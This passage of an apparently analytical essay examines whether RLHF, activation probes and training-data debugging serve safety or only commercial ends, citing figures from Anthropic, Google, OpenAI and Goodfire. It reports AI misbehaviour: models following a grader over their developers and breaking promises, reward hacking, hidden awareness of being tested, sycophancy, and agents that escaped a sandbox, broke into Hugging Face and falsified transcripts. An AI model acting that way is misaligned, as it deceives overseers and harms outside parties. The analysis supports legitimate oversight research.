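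Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Oliver called it "economically unviable". He believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might have made Sydney a viable product. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. One participant offered a compromise that fits both observations. RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones, which matter a lot to companies deciding whether to release a chatbot.

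Nielsen admired Christiano's essay but thought he was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. He compared alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the mechanism helps make the weapon possible. The comparison is too strong for RLHF, since companies had other ways to make chatbots behave, even if those worked less well. Christiano had argued that RLHF only made AI more useful and did not increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. The comparison still shows the weakness in that defence, because more useful AI attracts investment.

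### Models that learn to please the grader

Christiano had acknowledged that RLHF trains models to avoid what looks bad, and that some bad things look fine. As models improved, developers also relied more on automated graders, which check, for example, whether a program passes its tests. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

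Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developers' wishes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy would break the promise more often than the second if the model followed the grader, and less often if it cared only about its developers' wishes.

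The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The same tendency rose, on average, across 14 coding tests where the choice was only stylistic, such as which quotation mark to use. The team also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

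The experiment shows a risk in the wider practice of training models towards a score. It does not show that RLHF itself makes models dishonest, because customers do not use these models and the grader in the documents was automated. A model that follows its grader may also pass safety tests for the wrong reason, and interpretability could help detect this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that read the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

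By November 2026, Christiano was much more alarmed than he had been in 2023. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by warning of a high risk that within three years AI systems would take over and people would be unable to stop them. The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton and Christiano described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people.

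A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, under control. He was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast covers AI development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much RLHF added to the risk, but it does make a few weeks' acceleration look more harmful than it did in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano now wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

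### What carries over to interpretability

RLHF went from Atari games to a product with 100 million users in under six years, and OpenAI's competitors adopted it too. This is good evidence that commercial value can spread an alignment method quickly. Anyone who read the answers could see the improvement, which helped. Interpretability tools might spread as fast if they fixed faults that customers had already noticed, but the vendor of a tool that finds hidden faults has to convince customers that the faults exist.

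Unlike interpretability, RLHF changes what a model does without showing anyone why. The reward model scores only the answer, so RLHF works as well on an opaque model as on a readable one, and its success gave developers no incentive to keep models readable. It may have reduced demand for interpretability, since customers whose chatbot behaves acceptably have less reason to ask how it works inside.

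At first, customers and overseers both wanted chatbots to follow instructions and stop producing abuse. What customers bought met overseers' needs less well as models grew capable enough to work out what a grader wanted, because an answer that only looks right can sell as well as one that is right. Interpretability would have the same problem if customers settled for plausible explanations or developers rewarded models for what their activations appear to show. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" and argues that it leaves out protections no customer pays for, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

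The net effect depends on how the weeks of acceleration compare with the time that safety research gained, and Christiano conceded that this gain was smaller than he had hoped. He had hoped that an early start on RLHF would lead quickly to better methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. But he had underestimated the model size these methods needed by a factor of about 100, and most of the follow-up work did poorly with GPT-3. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

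His main defence is that RLHF was so useful that other companies would soon have developed it. If so, his team did little to speed up AI, but it also did little to bring forward the safety benefits. The same is true of any interpretability tool that companies badly want. Safety researchers who build it first can claim only the benefits of having it sooner, and those benefits are small if, as with RLHF, the planned follow-up work has to wait for larger models.

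## Probes as cheap filters in deployed models

Anthropic and Google already use probes to screen customers' conversations for dangerous requests. This is the best evidence so far for the value condition, because the probes do a job that would otherwise take far more computing power. But they work on models that nobody designed to be readable, which counts against the dependence condition.

### From activations to an alarm

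For each token, a model computes a list of activations, *h*. A linear probe multiplies every number in *h* by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability with the same function that reward models use:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*  and  *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Suppose *h* is (0.7, 0.1, 0.3), the weights are (4, −3, 2) and *b* is −2. Then *z* is 2.8 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 = 1.1, and the probe gives a 75% probability of harm. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) would give 1%. Training sets the weights and *b*, and the operator then chooses a threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the system blocks the answer, passes the conversation to a stronger check or saves it for a person to review. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harm.

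The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed *h*. A separate classifier model has to process the whole conversation again, using roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer.

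### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic built its filter to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and answers with separate language models and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In the new version, a probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores it, and the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores.

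The probe was hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If the same opening occurs in a harmful example and a harmless one, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that harmless opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. Each change reduced the number of attacks that got through.

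In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Each detector was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than a classifier a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, probably because the probe tended to make different mistakes.

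In December 2025, Anthropic ran the full system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges may have deserved refusal, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

The next table compares four versions of the filter. The dollar figures are calculated for a company that spends $100 million a year running its model, assuming the first version adds the published 23.7% to that cost.

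| System | Relative computing cost | Added to a $100 million bill | Traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 100 | $23.7 million | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | $35.6 million | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | $6.6 million | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | $0.8 million | 0.050% | 5.1 |

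The $0.8 million agrees with Anthropic's estimate that the new system adds roughly 1% to computing costs. The probe, though only a weighted sum, accounts for about $5.8 million of the saving, or a quarter. The rest came from checking in two stages with newer, more efficient classifiers, which had already cut the added cost to $6.6 million. Of that, $5.1 million (77%) went to the small first-stage classifier and $1.5 million to the larger one, which read about 10% of traffic. The probe replaces the small classifier at almost no cost and passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the cost of the larger one to $0.8 million.

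The gains in accuracy are less certain. Anthropic advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure is based on only 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the later comparison, the first version's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the two-stage system without a probe refused less often than the one with a probe. The low failure rate in the last row is based on a single serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, testers would have expected 1.7 such failures, so the difference could easily be chance.

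### Long prompts in Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples. The probes use only the user's side of a conversation. For comparison, the team used several Gemini models to classify the same prompts as harmful or not.

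The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all the tokens, failed almost completely on long prompts, which averaged around 900,000 tokens of nearly all harmless code. If 100 harmful tokens in such a prompt score +5 each and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt would catch the harmful tokens, but longer prompts are more likely to produce a high score by accident. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

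| Method | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
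| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The team's overall measure, weighted error, counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was much weaker on attacks that developed over several turns, and it missed 42% of the attacks in an automated adversarial test, compared with 21% for Flash. The running-average probe missed relatively few attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but it reads every layer and Anthropic trained it differently, so these figures don't show that it has the same problem.

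A false-alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 wrongly flagged prompts in every million, too many for a system that refuses every prompt the probe flags. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe's result in clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini products. The published error rates come from test sets, some of them synthetic, so the deployed probes may do better or worse.

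### A second model to read the text

Goodfire built a detector for the Japanese technology company Rakuten that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The system removes them before processing the message further. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the probe uses activations from a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of the model that answers the customer. Both models process the same message. A sparse autoencoder splits Llama's activations into features, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses those features to classify each token.

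This probe costs much more to run than one that reuses the main model's work, because a second model has to read every message. It was still 10 times cheaper than asking GPT-5 Mini to find the personal data and 500 times cheaper than asking Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the personal data and raises few false alarms, was 96%. At that score, at most about 8% of its flags could be wrong. When Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the data and write its answer, the score was 51%, so the activations held information that the model's written answers did not.

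To protect users' privacy, the team trained the detector only on synthetic messages, though it had to work on real ones. Probes that used raw activations performed much worse on real messages than on synthetic ones, while those that used sparse autoencoder features declined less. This surprised Goodfire because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. In a later interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire staff discussed why autoencoder features sometimes do worse than raw activations at this kind of detection.

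After fine-tuning, DeBERTa, a language model smaller than Llama, matched the probe on recall (the share of personal data found) when the detector had to mark exactly the right words, and beat it when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that once the second model is running, a customer can add probes for other things at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the existing ones. That is convenient, but Rakuten could have filtered personal data with a fine-tuned model, without any interpretability.

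### Does a probe need a readable model?

All three systems work on models that their developers designed for performance. None of the teams compared such a model with one designed to be readable, so the difference between *R* and *O*, the tool's worth on each, is unmeasured. In computing costs, that difference is at most about 1%, because Anthropic's filter adds only that much. A more readable Claude that ran 2% slower would therefore cost more than it saved. Readability might also make probes more accurate, which could be worth more. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its newer cybersecurity probes to cause friction for legitimate researchers, and fewer false alarms would presumably keep some of those customers happy.

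Rakuten's detector gives even less incentive to keep frontier models transparent. The probe reads the activations of a separate Llama model, so Rakuten could replace the model that answers its customers with a completely opaque one without affecting the detector.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so developers have to rebuild probes for every new model. This might favour designs that stay the same from one generation to the next. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes on prompts still work when numerical precision or the number of requests processed together changes, but neither change alters the model itself. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats probes that become outdated after a model update as a separate problem. It also warns that a probe can separate test examples almost perfectly without having learned to identify malicious content,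 so developers have to check a rebuilt probe as well as train it.

Rebuilding a probe still takes little work, because the developer can reuse the labelled conversations and only has to fit new weights to the new model's activations. Google DeepMind needed a few thousand prompts. The probe it selected did not need training on very long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs, and the best one performed about as well as the team's own. Anthropic released six new cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Cyber Security News. Shared rules might reduce the work further. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes a research project, GAVEL, that combines small concepts such as "create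 content" and "personal information" into rules intended for any model.

Probes need only activations, so they should also work on latent reasoning. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives some support for this. Its probes for sabotage by AI models outperformed every text monitor that was given only the model's actions, and they did not need the chain of thought. They also worked better on more capable models. But this is indirect evidence about latent reasoning. A latent-reasoning model might represent the same plan differently on each pass through its layers, and a probe trained on one pass could miss it on another.

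If probes do carry over, their success could make models less readable. A developer who gives up written reasoning loses a way to catch misbehaviour. Cheap probes would partly replace it, which raises *O* and makes the opaque design more attractive. The developer could then show customers and regulators a working monitor, even though people could no longer follow the model's reasoning themselves.

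### Uses beyond misuse

In February 2026, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Gemini paper, wrote that researchers had not really shown that model internals do anything important yet "other than misuse probes". He was writing in the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, his defence of research on training models with signals from their activations. By contrast, he thought chain of thought was easy to read and clearly useful. He did not trust any existing lie detector, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in safety reports experimental.

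Later work has weakened that judgment somewhat. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The team confirmed its case studies with other methods. On a test that required AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. The method is much closer to what overseers need than a misuse filter is, because it can reveal what a model does not mention.

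Other new probes are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating to get a high score, and probes that detect it in real time. Developers have a commercial reason to want these, since a model that cheats on its tests may also deliver software that doesn't work. The sabotage probes could also be useful. However, *Telling FIBS* cautions that false positives may be a problem and that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs.

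These tools were missing when investigators could have used them. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 written transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. OpenAI concluded that its monitor for written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Nanda's comparison with chain of thought therefore still holds for the year's most serious incident.

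Self-assessment can also detect misuse with little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of a conversation immediately after each response. Claude's calculations for the conversation are still stored at that point, so the rating needs only a short extra instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. The rating comes too late to stop the response it assesses, whereas a probe can interrupt a response midway. But self-assessment needs no labelled activations and no rebuilding for each new model, and Zhang and colleagues report that it improves as the models do. However, it depends on the model reporting honestly, so it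 is better suited to catching misuse by customers than misbehaviour by the model.

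## Tracing Olmo's bad behaviour to its training data

A probe can block a dangerous request to a deployed model, but it doesn't change the training that made the model willing to answer. Developers also want to know which training data caused a fault, ideally before they pay to train on it. In June 2026, Goodfire published a method for finding this out and tested it mainly on data from Olmo, a family of language models built by the non-profit institute Ai2. Ai2 releases its training data, recipes and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights, so outsiders can rerun one stage of training with a single change. That September, Ai2 (2026) presented Goodfire's project as an example of what this openness makes possible.

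### What preference training teaches

After Olmo has learned to predict text, it learns to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs. Ai2 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to minimise

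−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(*p*⁺ / *p*₀⁺) − log(*p*⁻ / *p*₀⁻)

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, *p*₀⁺ and *p*₀⁻ are the same probabilities before preference training, and σ is the function that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At first Δ is 0 and the quantity that training minimises is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ rises to 1.39 and the quantity falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

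Learning any difference between chosen and rejected answers helps reduce this number, whether or not the developer wanted the model to learn it. If the chosen answers reason better but also contain more emojis, the model learns both. The labels in Dolci are also fairly rough. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in almost half the pairs a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. A GPT model judged most of the others.

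Some pairs teach the opposite of what a developer would want. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* quotes a prompt in which a rogue AI, in a fictional world without ethics, has to find a dealer who sells a certain substance in discreet packaging. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

### Predicting the changes

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe the full method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Ai2's example answers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the model's activations. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, which another language model labelled.

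Before any preference training, the team ran all the pairs through this model and recorded which features were active in each answer. A feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a concept is the average over the cluster of features that represents it. If six of the ten features in a cluster for refusing are active only in the rejected answer and the other four score 0, the pair scores −0.6, so training on it teaches the model to refuse less.

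The team also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic and compared each group's average score with the average for all the other pairs. If the refusal score averaged −0.4 among requests for illegal goods and +0.1 elsewhere, the difference would be −0.5. This comparison removes effects that are common to all topics. For example, chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues kept only the effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

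They then ran the preference training and measured what had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58. Many of those kinds made up about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much effect on the model.

The team measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset and in terms of the same features, so the R² of 0.9 does not show that the method can predict 90% of what a model will do with new customers. The autoencoder captured only 83% of the variance in the model's activations on this data, and the method cannot detect anything in the other 17%. A person still has to review the clusters and decide which ones matter.

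The method's main advantage is that developers don't have to name the fault in advance. One cluster contained stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers told the story in detail and the rejected ones politely declined. No developer would have written a test for this. *where do llm values come from*, a forum post on related research, calls Goodfire's work a good example of predicting the effects of training. It also notes that another method works only if researchers already know what type of behaviour to test for.

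### Removing the harmful examples

The predictions suggested that preference training would make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, and standard safety tests confirmed it. To find the pairs responsible, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. This gave them a direction that represents refusal, which they used like a simple probe to score both answers in every pair. They ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the rejected answer expressed refusal than the chosen one. Then they deleted the top 5%, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci, and repeated the preference training from the same starting point.

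They did this for four models, including two versions of Olmo. The largest, Tulu 3 70B, is a Llama model that Ai2 fine-tuned, and its preference training used an older Ai2 dataset. In the table, "before" means before preference training, and accuracy is the average score on 17 tests, mostly of mathematics and reasoning.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | All pairs | 5% deleted | Accuracy: before | All pairs | 5% deleted |
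| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 54.1% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 58.8% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 62.2% |

Deleting the pairs undid the damage in every case, and three of the models became safer than they had been before preference training. Accuracy stayed within one point of its level when the models were trained on all the pairs. The smaller Olmo had lost very little safety in preference training, so the other models are better evidence that the problem was serious.

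Goodfire says training on the debugged dataset improves both safety and performance. Compared with the models before preference training, that holds for all but Llama 3.1 8B, which became more accurate but no safer. Models trained on the edited data answered 2 to 5 percentage points fewer harmless requests than those trained on all the pairs, though still more than before preference training. For the two smallest models, the team tried deleting 1%, 3% and 5% of the data and reported the best result, so those figures may slightly overstate the benefit. Using the same refusal scores to change the training objective, instead of deleting data, cut Olmo 3 7B's harmful answers to 1.4%, but the model then failed to answer about a fifth of the harmless requests.

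Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* tested whether tracing a fault requires examining a model's internals. It studied an older Olmo model that refused harmful requests but complied when the user added a formatting instruction. For example, the model would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user asked for no more than 50 words. The researchers ranked 378,000 preference pairs in three ways: with a probe, with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was, and with a method that estimates each pair's influence from the adjustments it would cause in training.

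Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than either alternative. Scanning the data cost about $30 with the probe (not counting the work of building it), $320 with the influence method and $500 with the language model. For the smallest deletion tested, however, the two more expensive methods did better. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the same 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing all the data written by four of the 20 models that produced the answers. Once the probe had identified those four, this edit required only a record of which model wrote each answer.

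| Step | What Goodfire used | Could someone do it without internals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting changes | Preference pairs and the model's activations | A language model could read the pairs, but would have to guess what training on them would do |
| Tracing a known fault | Preference pairs and a probe | Yes, at more than ten times the cost in the older experiment |
| Editing the data | Preference pairs | Yes, once the pairs are known |
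| Checking the result | Intermediate versions of the model and standard tests | Yes |

Ai2's openness mattered at every step because Goodfire was an outsider. Leon Bergen, a lead researcher, told Ai2 that his team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. But a company debugging its own model already has the data and the intermediate versions. Publishing how a model was made is also different from building it to be readable. Goodfire's tools worked on Llama and Olmo even though both are ordinary transformers.

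### Faults that survived the editing

Bhalla and colleagues had much less success with narrow faults. After preference training, Llama's answers to 100 prompts about sensitive topics contained 412 web links that led nowhere, up from 37. The team deleted every pair whose chosen answer contained certain links, almost 4% of the data, and the number fell only to 354. Deleting the pairs about dying fish did not stop the model from writing stories about them. The model had also learned to recognise which public test a question came from, which makes its test scores harder to trust. It named the right test 8% of the time before preference training and 25% after. When the team deleted the relevant pairs, the figure was 28%. Among the narrow faults, only the reduction in links that led nowhere was statistically significant.

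The fish stories may have survived because the fine-tuning data from the previous stage contained many more of them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the same difficulty with traits that Google's Gemini picks up during fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping some sets of prompts from the data left these traits in place, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the answers removed the traits. The behaviour seems to spread through something in the answers that filters do not detect.

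The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* offers a related explanation, based on experiments on Olmo 3 7B. Many behaviours reappeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding or reasoning examples. Their best guess is that these behaviours emerge when the model starts to act like an assistant, rather than being learned from a few bad examples. The main exception they found was refusal, which was much easier to filter out. Goodfire's best result is therefore for the behaviour probably best suited to its method, and developers should not expect the same success with other faults.

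Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, illustrates another limit. Goodfire expected preference training to increase it, but the average over 15 tests barely changed. The method did find one exception, which was that the model had begun to praise people who sent it nonsensical questions about physics. The best intervention removed less than half of that increase. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference training more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement. The two results come from different tests, so they do not directly contradict each other. But if sycophancy can come from neutral data, as that paper's title indicates, a search for sycophantic examples could miss much of the cause. The researchers found a likely source by training the model on different parts of the dataset,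 without looking inside it. Pairs that matched a large model against a small one produced more sycophancy than pairs that GPT had judged.

### Debugging at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers have also used interpretability to examine their own models, mostly to assess faults rather than repair them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, described an experiment in which researchers suppressed features associated with the suspicion of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This was a useful warning about how far to trust its good behaviour, but Anthropic still released the model.

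The method that describes activations in words also helped Anthropic diagnose faults in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using it could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the training data. Goodfire's method always needs the data, so developers could use the first method to get an idea of what is wrong with a model and Goodfire's to find which examples to change. But a diagnosis saves a developer money only if it changes what the developer trains or releases, and there is still little public evidence that this happens.

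OpenAI researchers came closer to a repair in 2025. They fine-tuned models on wrong answers in a narrow field, such as bad medical advice, and the models began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. By comparing the models' features before and after fine-tuning, they found one associated with toxic characters that strongly influenced the change. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples reversed the change. However, the researchers had created the fault on purpose, so no product decision depended on the explanation. OpenAI's interest later became more practical. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches.

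The best-known fault in an OpenAI product is a counterexample. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people to an extreme degree and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to particular activations or weights. Potts, an interpretability researcher, writes that he would have been convinced of the field's value for safety if it had played a meaningful part in this case.

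Goodfire draws a different lesson from the same episode in its essay on optimism. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", but the company learned only from users how serious the problem was. Goodfire argues that with good debugging tools, OpenAI might have identified the specific change in behaviour behind the testers' impression and found its cause in time.

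The Olmo experiments only partly support this, though it is plausible. They show that a tool can pick out a kind of flattery that standard tests miss, but also that the tool failed to remove it. OpenAI also released its update despite a tester's warning. Measurements might have been more persuasive than the tester's impression, but an ordinary sycophancy test could have provided them too. Interpretability would have been most useful if nobody had thought to test for flattery.

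### What a developer would pay for

The developer buys the debugging tool and does not need to persuade customers that explanations are valuable. The tool pays for itself if it prevents enough failed training runs. For a small model, the saving in computing costs is modest. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that one preference-training run of Olmo 3 7B takes about 40 hours on a single graphics chip. At $2.50 an hour, the price Goodfire used in its estimates, a run costs $100. A $30 scan would therefore break even if it prevented a failed run about three times in ten. Both the scan and the run cost more for a larger model, so the break-even rate would stay roughly the same while the possible saving grew.

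Savings on computing are probably the smaller part of the benefit. When a model's safety scores fall after training on 260,000 pairs, its developer has to work out which pairs caused the drop, and each wrong guess takes up researchers' time and another training run. A fault that reaches customers can cost far more. Goodfire is building its method into Silico, a product for companies that train models. This makes the value condition plausible, though a published demonstration on free data doesn't show that companies will pay for the method.

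The dependence condition looks weaker, since Goodfire did not test whether its tools work better on a more readable model. A more readable design might reduce the 17% of activation variance that the autoencoder missed, or separate entangled concepts. For instance, when Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from using bold text, it often used fewer tables and emojis too. But the most successful edit needed only a refusal direction, which they found in all four models without any special design.

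Developers' and overseers' interests overlap more here than in many other uses of interpretability, since both want to know what a model has learned by accident. They overlap least for faults that customers like. A developer will gladly pay to remove dead links, but flattery can make a product more popular, and finding it does not give the developer a reason to remove it.

The same savings also speed up capabilities research, because each failed run a developer avoids frees computing power and staff for other experiments. Tracing can also show which data to add. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes researchers who traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training data and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. A developer who wanted a more capable model could use that finding immediately. In Goodfire's own experiments, harmful answers fell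 by 6 to 15 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed, but a company that bought the tool could just as easily use it to raise accuracy.

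## Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability

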